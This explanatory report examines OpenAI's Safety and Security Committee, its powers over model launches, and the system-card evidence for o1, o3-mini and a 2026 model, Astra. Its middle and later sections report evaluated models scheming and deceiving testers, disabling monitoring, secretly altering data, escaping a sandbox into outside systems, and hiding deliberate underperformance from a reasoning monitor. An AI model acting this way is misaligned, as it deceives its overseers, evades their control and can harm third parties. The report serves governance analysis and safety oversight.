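# The OpenAI Safety and Security Committee's role in reviewing model launches, from o1 onward

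## What is the Safety and Security Committee, and where does it sit in a launch decision?

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Before a major model release, the company's leadership briefs the committee on the results of safety tests, and the committee can hold the release back. Staff test the models, an internal advisory group judges the risk, and executives make the launch decision, which the committee oversees. The extent of the committee's power over that decision is hard to establish because OpenAI has described its powers differently in almost every document since 2024, and the contract on which they now partly rest is not public.

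### Formation and members

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024 and disclosed in the same post that it had begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees were also members, including Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Its members therefore included the chief executive and several of the people responsible for the safety practices under review. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, when he became a director.

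After the review, OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), dated 16 September. The first was to make the committee an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on, as did Nakasone and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the committee had reviewed the launch of the o1 model.

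Two years later, Kolter is still chair. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, listed D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman among the Foundation's directors in September 2026, and there is no public sign that any of them has left the committee. Paul Christiano joined the board that month and became the committee's fifth member. He is a researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback while at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

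### The steps of a launch decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks, sets the rules for a launch. Under this policy, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented new route.

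The policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release. Staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. Staff test a version that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. A model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report.

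The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts. If the model has reached High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could occur in the planned release, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes others.

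The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, and "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final go/no-go decision. The framework defines Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts any remaining risk and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The committee comes in only after that. It receives "visibility into processes", and it can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The framework then gives the board the power to overturn a decision or order a different course if it sees the need, so on a plain reading the committee can review a decision but only the full board can overrule it. No step in this sequence requires a launch to wait for the committee. The rule that leadership briefs the committee on major releases comes from the September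 2024 announcement and has no equivalent in the framework.

There is some doubt about who now runs the evaluations, which are the first step. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. That team ran the evaluations under the original policy. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters to the committee because its view of a model starts from the team's measurements.

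### What changed in the framework, and what has not yet changed

OpenAI adopted the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before the committee existed (OpenAI, 2023). Staff scored each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories, once without safeguards and once with them (the post-mitigation score). The company could release only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, and could continue developing only those at high or below.

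The April 2025 version has no such score. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no operational part, and stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now called flawed. A model that reaches High can still be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents this as a move to stronger requirements. That may be right about the safeguards, since the new reports must include evidence on each one. But the change makes a board committee's job harder. Directors could check a score of medium against a rule, but they have to understand the evidence to question a judgement that a set of safeguards is sufficient.

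OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and split the old category of model autonomy, keeping only self-improvement under close tracking. A new clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the adjustment publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

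The 2025 text also removed several duties to inform or consult the board. In the 2023 version, the Preparedness team had to send the board a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group's chair had to share each case with the board when sending it to leadership, and the directors were to receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". Leadership also had to consult the board on appointments to the group. The 2025 text names the committee for the first time and gives it the right to require information, but the committee has to know what to request.

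The 2025 version of the framework is out of date by its own terms. OpenAI undertook to review it at least once a year and expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level. The framework has no finished safeguards for that level and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to both developments in a post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way.

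As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished rewrite of the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and still linked to the April 2025 version. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described the company's precautions in practice, from research through external release, but did not update the framework. The published rules still give the committee the same role in a launch as they did in April 2025, before the restructuring changed its legal position.

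### From recommending to halting

In May 2024 the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Under the September 2024 announcement, it would, "along with the full board", exercise oversight over launches, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The wording leaves unclear whether the committee's directors can delay a launch on their own or need the rest of the board, including Altman, to act with them.

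OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written in February 2025 ahead of the AI summit in Paris, says that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one, but no longer mentions the full board. This may reflect a real change, but it looks more like a loose summary, because the passage links back to the September announcement. Two months later, the new Preparedness Framework placed the power to reverse decisions with the board.

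The firmest wording dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) deals with the committee in four paragraphs:

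- On safety and security matters, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and keeps the authorities that the nonprofit's board granted it in a written consent of 15 September 2024. A contract between the nonprofit and the company will add "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
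- The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors receive.
- The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can go as far as "halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.

The committee's power to stop a release fills a gap in the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, leadership can release a model that stays below the High capability threshold or whose safeguards pass, but the memorandum lets the committee stop it anyway. The chair's right to information also partly replaces the reporting that OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025, although it covers what the company's directors see, which may be less than the Safety Advisory Group sees.

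Delaware's terms are close to California's. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its Statement of No Objection, describes the same power to halt a release and calls the committee "a critical decision maker". But the committee "will have" this power in the Delaware summary, whereas it "has and will continue to have" it in the California memorandum, which also describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". If California's wording is accurate, the committee could already halt a launch before the restructuring, when OpenAI was publicly describing only a power to delay one.

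These commitments have some legal weight. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the California memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. But the clause on material changes to the committee's authority requires the nonprofit only to notify the attorney general in advance, not to get the attorney general's consent.

OpenAI's newest policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds almost nothing to the committee's powers. OpenAI uses it to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the new framework, the company presents material updates of the document to the committee, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, "for oversight". The framework gives the committee no other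 task and no role in launches. For deployment decisions, it refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that makes the chief executive the final decision-maker. The omission could matter because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework, as Not For Private Gain noted. It is not obvious that bypassing the committee in a launch would count as a violation.

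### Oversight, approval or veto

Oversight means that the committee may examine a decision, demand information and question the people responsible, who still make the decision. The documents since September 2024 all support at least this much. But the word is used loosely. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addresses the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council together as bodies with "oversight responsibility for safety", whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise and the committee can do more.

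The documents since October 2025 clearly support the view that the committee has a veto, meaning the power to stop a launch that leadership wants. The support is in the paragraph on halting releases. Not For Private Gain, which rarely praises OpenAI, rated the company compliant on this point because Kolter had testified in May 2026 that there had been two formal delay requests. The case for a veto before the restructuring is weaker and rests on the ambiguous sentence from September 2024 and California's use of the present tense.

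A right of approval would be stronger than a veto because a launch could not go ahead until the committee agreed. A committee short of time or information could then stop a launch by doing nothing, whereas to use a veto it would have to object. The "effective approval right" suggests this kind of power, but "effective" may mean only that the committee's objection would be decisive, which would make the right a veto. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which of its actions count as "relating to safety and security". They might include every major launch, or only those where a model nears a threshold.

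The documents that could settle this are unpublished. One is the contract that grants the approval right, which OpenAI had to give to California's attorney general. Another is the board's written consent of September 2024, which first gave the committee its authority. The memorandum quotes only one phrase of it. The Support and Services Agreement, which governs the staff and resources that the company provides to the nonprofit, is also unpublished, but it affects the committee's ability to use its formal power more than the power itself.

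The committee can veto a release but cannot order one. Under the only launch procedure OpenAI has published, the chief executive still makes the decision to go ahead. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, described the committee as having the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models, which is fair only as a description of the veto.

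## What did the committee review in the case of o1?

In the September 2024 post announcing the committee's independence, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the "safety and security criteria" for judging whether o1 was fit to launch, as well as the results of the model's safety evaluations. OpenAI also wrote that the committee and the full board "reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 release". The post gives no date for the review, no verdict and no conditions. The AI Report, a newsletter, wrote that the committee had approved o1 for release, but OpenAI's post mentions only a review.

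### Criteria and results

Reviewing the criteria means judging whether staff tested for the right dangers and whether they were right about which findings would have kept the model from release, while reviewing the results means accepting those criteria and checking whether the model met them.

OpenAI's persuasion tests show the difference between reviewing results and reviewing criteria. Staff compared the models' arguments with those people made on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The models ranked at roughly the 70th to 80th percentile of humans, according to Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?*, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. A director reviewing the results would want to know whether the percentile was accurate, while one reviewing the criteria might ask why a model that argues better than most people, and can do so at enormous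 scale, should count only as a medium risk.

According to OpenAI's post, the committee reviewed both the criteria for launching o1 and the results of its safety evaluations, which is more demanding than reviewing either alone. But OpenAI had already "used" these criteria, and it is unclear whether the committee could have changed them. In the same post, OpenAI promises that the committee will approve the framework for later launches, which suggests that it had no such say over o1.

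The "safety assessment" in the other sentence is probably the overall judgement that staff drew from the results. If so, the board may have seen a conclusion while the committee saw the evidence for it, but this reading is based on only two sentences.

### When the review took place

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and the system card it published that day gives dates for the outside testing (OpenAI, 2024). Red teamers, outside experts who look for ways a model could cause harm, had access to successive versions from early August. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, received an early o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and a later o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. The post about the committee appeared four days after the release.

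At least part of the committee's review came before the launch, since OpenAI (2024) cited "board-level review processes, including by our Safety & Security Committee" in the release announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*. If the directors waited for METR to finish, they had at most three days to review the results. They may instead have followed the results as they came in.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was probably still on the committee when it reviewed o1. He had been a member since May, and the September post describes the committee's independence in the future tense. TIME reported that Altman "is stepping down", and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, treated the departure as news on 17 September. However, the post does not give the date he left, and he may have stood aside from the discussion of o1.

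The committee also probably could not have stopped o1-preview by itself. The board's written consent on the committee's authority dates from 15 September, three days after the release, and until then the committee's public mandate was only to make recommendations. So the o1 review looks like advice to the board, and it is weak evidence of how the committee would use a power to delay launches.

### What there was to review in September

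OpenAI has not published the documents the committee received. The system card is the best available guide to their contents because it reports the tests that OpenAI and its outside partners ran before the release.

Under the 2023 Preparedness Framework, the models needed a post-mitigation score of medium or below. The Safety Advisory Group judged o1-preview and o1-mini as follows:

- persuasion: medium
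- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats: medium
- cybersecurity: low
- model autonomy: low

The overall rating was medium, the same as the highest of the four, so both models could go out.

The group gave the safety-trained models the same ratings as the versions without safety training, "to err on the side of caution", so both models would have met the rule without safeguards. The launch depended mainly on the two medium ratings, because raising either one by a level would have blocked it.

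OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It argued that the added risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, while novices lack laboratory skills that a model cannot supply. To test persuasion, staff also had the models play games against other AI models. In one, Sherwood News reported, o1 tried to persuade another model to give it money and succeeded about 25% of the time before safeguards and 11% after. In another, it had to trick GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, into using a codeword, and safeguards reduced its success rate only from about 50% to 40%.

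The ratings do not reflect some of the most interesting findings. During one hacking test, a bug kept the target system from starting. A version of o1-preview without safety training scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI called this benign but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal.

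Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes. The model sometimes complied during testing so that it would be deployed and could then pursue the goal Apollo had given it. Apollo judged that o1-preview could not cause a catastrophe this way, though it called this judgement subjective, and it recommended monitoring the reasoning of models in high-stakes work. METR found that the models did no better on its autonomy tasks than the best public model, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. It believed that better tooling or a little further training would raise the scores. The committee would have missed this warning if it saw only the "low" rating for autonomy.

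In the card's explanation of the ratings, OpenAI credits the Safety Advisory Group and does not mention the committee. On release day, however, the technology site Geeky Gadgets wrote that the group, the committee and the board had all reviewed the models' risk profiles and safety measures. The article gives no source for this statement, which may come from OpenAI's original web page for the card. That page now carries the December version. The article is consistent with OpenAI's post of 16 September and adds that the review covered safeguards, but it does not give a verdict either.

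### The tested model and the released model

Most of the o1-preview figures in the September card describe a near-final version of the model. For hacking, OpenAI also gave scores for the final version. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had 12 attempts at each challenge. The table includes results from the December card, which OpenAI produced with an updated method.

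| Model | Card | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, rescored | December | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, near-final | December | 46.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

The score on professional-level challenges almost tripled between the near-final and final versions of o1-preview. The rise in the high-school score looks larger but matters less, because OpenAI does not use high-school challenges in its risk ratings.

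The low cybersecurity rating was probably still right. The final model scored about as well as the version without safety training, which the Safety Advisory Group had also rated low, and 7.3% is a poor score on professional challenges. Still, reviewers need to know which version produced the results, because late changes to a model can alter a score severalfold. For a model close to a threshold, such a change could decide whether OpenAI may release it. The testing method matters too. When OpenAI rescored o1-preview for the December card, its collegiate result rose from 0% to 25%, which OpenAI described as a slight change.

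### The December release

It is unclear which models "o1" referred to in the September post. The "o1 release" can only have been o1-preview and o1-mini, but OpenAI was also preparing a stronger model called o1. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a research post published the same day as the release, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American high-school students on a single attempt, compared with 45% for o1-preview. The committee may have seen early safety results for the full model, but it cannot have seen most of the evidence for the December launch, because red teamers did not get access to that model until October.

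OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December with a new system card. The ratings were the same in all four categories. The card's explanation of them again credits the Safety Advisory Group without mentioning the committee, so it is unclear from this explanation whether the committee reviewed the launch separately.

The committee had more to review this time. When Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers had a different goal, the model tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system in 5% of cases. In a separate data-processing task, it secretly altered the data to serve its own goal in 19% of cases. When confronted afterwards, it almost always denied what it had done or made up an explanation. METR found that an agent built on an earlier version of o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. The American and British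 AI safety institutes also tested a version, but OpenAI left their results out of the system card. NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, reported that National Security Agency experts had helped with the hacking tests.

Readers soon noticed that o1 scored worse than o1-preview on several tests in the card. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued mainly that OpenAI had tested a weaker version for dangerous capabilities, labelled the results "o1" and published them alongside a stronger model. The card also seemed to leave out o1 pro, a more powerful version launched at the same time. Mowshowitz expected the released o1 to be no higher than medium risk in any category, but warned that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model as medium.

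An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had already conceded part of this, writing that staff had run the preparedness tests on an earlier version that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Asked why OpenAI did not retest and revise the card, Roon answered that fast progress meant the company had to write more cards than before, and that these tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. That defence does not answer the objection, because a safety certificate is only useful if it applies to the model people can use. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for comment on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

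On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the web version of the card that explained more fully which versions of the model staff had tested. They had run the tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and deceptive reasoning on the released model, and had used a near-final version for the external red teaming and the preparedness tests. In the opening sections of the original card, OpenAI (2024) had warned only that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly".

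The addition shows that Mowshowitz was wrong about some of the safety tests but right about the ones that mattered most for the launch rule, since the risk ratings were based on the near-final version. OpenAI defended this by saying that the two versions had the same base model and that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, so it had "determined" that the earlier results still applied.

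That reasoning is weaker than it sounds for cybersecurity. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributed o1's lower hacking scores mostly to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is right, a version of o1 that followed instructions better would probably have scored higher. The rating would probably not have changed, since o1-preview had the higher scores and was still rated low risk. But a board committee could usefully question whether old results apply to a new version, and OpenAI did not say who made that judgement. The card also does not cover the improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, two days before adding this explanation.

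OpenAI was clearer in its later system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in January 2025. OpenAI listed the versions it had tested and ran almost all the tests on the version it launched. The exceptions were the red teaming that informed its risk recommendations and two persuasion tests with human participants.

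## Which later launches does OpenAI say the committee reviewed?

OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed o1, but it has been much less specific about later launches. In February 2025 it wrote only that the committee oversees major releases. It did not mention the committee when it explained the launch decisions for o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Zico Kolter's court testimony is good evidence that the committee kept reviewing models after o1, but he did not identify them.

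### Who gets the credit in the system cards

The table shows who OpenAI says made the risk decision for o1 and several later launches. It does not cover the cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.6, so the pattern may have exceptions.

| Launch | Date | Who gets credit for the risk decision | Does that explanation name the committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Safety Advisory Group | No |
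| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Safety Advisory Group | No |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | No |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | No system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Safety Advisory Group (recommendation), OpenAI leadership (decision) | No |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | "We" | No |

In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) described the usual steps. Staff ran the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group set a risk level for each category and recommended an overall rating of medium. o3-mini was the first model to reach medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering, although it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. A board committee would have good reason to ask about this change, but OpenAI describes no review after the Safety Advisory Group's and does not say who made the final decision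 to launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is clearer on this point. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership used the same report when deciding that the safeguards were good enough to release Astra. This follows the published procedure up to the committee's review. The public card summarises the internal report and omits details that could help attackers. The committee may have read the full report, but OpenAI mentions only the group and leadership using it.

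An appendix to the same card covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In it, OpenAI writes that "we are treating" both as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but does not attribute the decision to any particular body.

### What a missing mention shows

A system card describes what staff tested and how they judged the results. The committee oversees that judgement, so a card that doesn't mention the committee is weak evidence that no review took place. For example, in the September 2024 o1 card, OpenAI credited the ratings to the Safety Advisory Group alone, although the committee had also reviewed the launch. The public knows about the committee's review only because OpenAI mentioned it elsewhere.

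Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee has done other reviews of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes a passage from the trial transcript in which he recalled "many other times" when the committee had asked for information or more data "prior to final review". So a final review seems to be a normal step before a launch. This is the best public evidence that the reviews continued after o1, but it describes a general practice, and nobody outside OpenAI can match it to o3-mini or any other particular model. Kolter testified in May 2026, almost four months before the Astra launch.

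Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these cards whether the committee saw a model's results, which version it saw, or whether it agreed with the staff. This matters most when people dispute a launch. Not For Private Gain noted, for example, that some critics have claimed OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In such a dispute, a dated statement of the committee's view would give both sides something to check. One sentence in each card, giving the date of the briefing and whether the committee objected, would be enough and would not help an attacker.

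### Which releases count as major

Under the September 2024 rule, leadership briefs the committee on "major model releases", but OpenAI did not define the term in that post. The definition matters for models such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched without a system card two months after writing in its Paris summit update that it regularly publishes cards for "new frontier AI systems". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier system.

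GPT-4.1 could still have been a major release, since "major" could refer to a model's number of users or commercial importance as well as to new capabilities. If OpenAI uses "major" and "frontier" to mean the same thing, leadership probably did not have to brief the committee on GPT-4.1. If it uses "major" more broadly, the committee may have reviewed the model even though OpenAI published no system card for it.

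System cards don't reliably show which launches are major. In the Paris update, OpenAI listed cards for Sora, which generates video, and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Both are products as much as models. It did not list o3-mini, whose card was a week old. OpenAI also promised a card for deep research, an agent that writes research reports, "before we expand access", so some people already had the product without a card.

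The later additions to the Astra card raise a similar question. Sol and Luna received the same capability ratings and safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI did not test Luna for Critical biological capability because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. A committee could reasonably treat that launch as routine. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Letting an existing model run continuously could change the risk, and a rule about model releases might not cover it.

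### GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI paused

A record of the committee's view would be most useful for Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out this rating. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

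By then OpenAI had already paused some of its research because of the Hugging Face break-in, which it had disclosed in July and which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September describe several pauses, which are easy to confuse:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.
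- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. This included some of Astra's training.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.
- From 7 August it paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. A significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

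Not all of this delayed the model released on 3 September. For example, the large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, but it gave no original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe the pauses as the company's own decisions and do not name the committee. The committee could still have been involved in any of these decisions, since the restructuring agreements allow it to order the company to reduce a risk as well as halt a release.

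### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

OpenAI wanted safeguards against people using Astra for cyberattacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had requested. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks more reliably. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

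To prevent unauthorised actions, OpenAI required new alignment tests before staff could use Astra models internally. It also set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and check its actions. During development, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It added a similar system for customers, which can pause or end a conversation.

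The Preparedness Framework had not specified safeguards for the Critical level, so leadership had to decide whether these measures were enough without a finished standard. An independent review would be especially useful then, and a reviewer could ask many questions based on the system card.

OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, got different results when they tested how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI's experts asked it to attack a widely used browser without guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results can be right because the targets and conditions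 were different. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating.

In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had only three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. For these reasons, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

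The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute noted that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and said it could not yet tell how much this affected the results.

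The findings on monitoring are the most relevant to the committee, because its view of a model depends on test scores. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate mistakes when told to, but not that it hid anything in its real evaluations. Still, it gives directors less reason to trust that a low score means a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

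The main text of Astra's system card does not name the committee, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on launch day. The card describes the Safety Advisory Group making recommendations and leadership deciding, but does not give the committee's view. OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model's alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. That decision may have been sound, and the committee may have examined it closely.

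### The committee in other announcements

In its Paris summit update, OpenAI described the committee's oversight of major releases in the present tense. This was the closest it came to a general statement that the reviews had continued. The update came a week after the o3-mini launch but did not link the committee to that model or any other.

OpenAI has said that the committee will also oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain, but it is not publicly known whether the company had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its models. The incident happened during testing, so the committee's role in the investigation reveals little about launches. However, OpenAI is willing to name the committee when describing its response to a safety problem, which makes the committee's omission from the Astra documents more noticeable.

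When the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee in September 2026, it wrote that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI", including the company. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, so Kolter is no longer the only committee member with that kind of access without being a director.

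### The promises of September 2024

When OpenAI made the committee independent, it promised that the committee and the full board would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models. These reports were for directors, so OpenAI did not break the promise by keeping them private. Kolter has described asking for more data, which suggests that the committee does receive such information, and perhaps that it was not always enough. How regularly the reports arrive is unknown, and the April 2025 framework dropped the earlier requirement to send the board a monthly report.

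OpenAI also promised the directors reports on monitoring after release, but there is less public evidence of these. OpenAI does monitor released models, and it updated the Astra card on three dates in September 2026. In those updates, it corrected health scores, clarified the limits of the alignment tests and added new models and products, but did not report how Astra had behaved since launch. A useful report to the committee would also need to cover gaps in the monitoring. For some API requests, for example, the system can raise an alert but cannot piece together the whole conversation or pause it automatically.

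The most ambitious promise was an "integrated safety and security framework with clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closest, but it fits that description only partly, because its main test for a model at the High level is a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. In its summary of responsibilities, OpenAI gives the committee oversight of leadership's decisions on safeguards. The summary does not include approving the criteria themselves, although the committee may have approved the framework separately.

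OpenAI does not have a single integrated framework. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it acknowledged that the new framework overlapped in some areas with the Preparedness Framework and said that the two together described its practices.

The rewrite of the safety rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could still fulfil its 2024 promise. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the existing document dates from 2023, although models are now reaching the Critical thresholds it set. OpenAI wrote that the new version would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, which is close to what it had promised. It also said it intended to involve external organisations, but it did not say whether the committee would have to approve the result.

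## Has the committee ever delayed a release?

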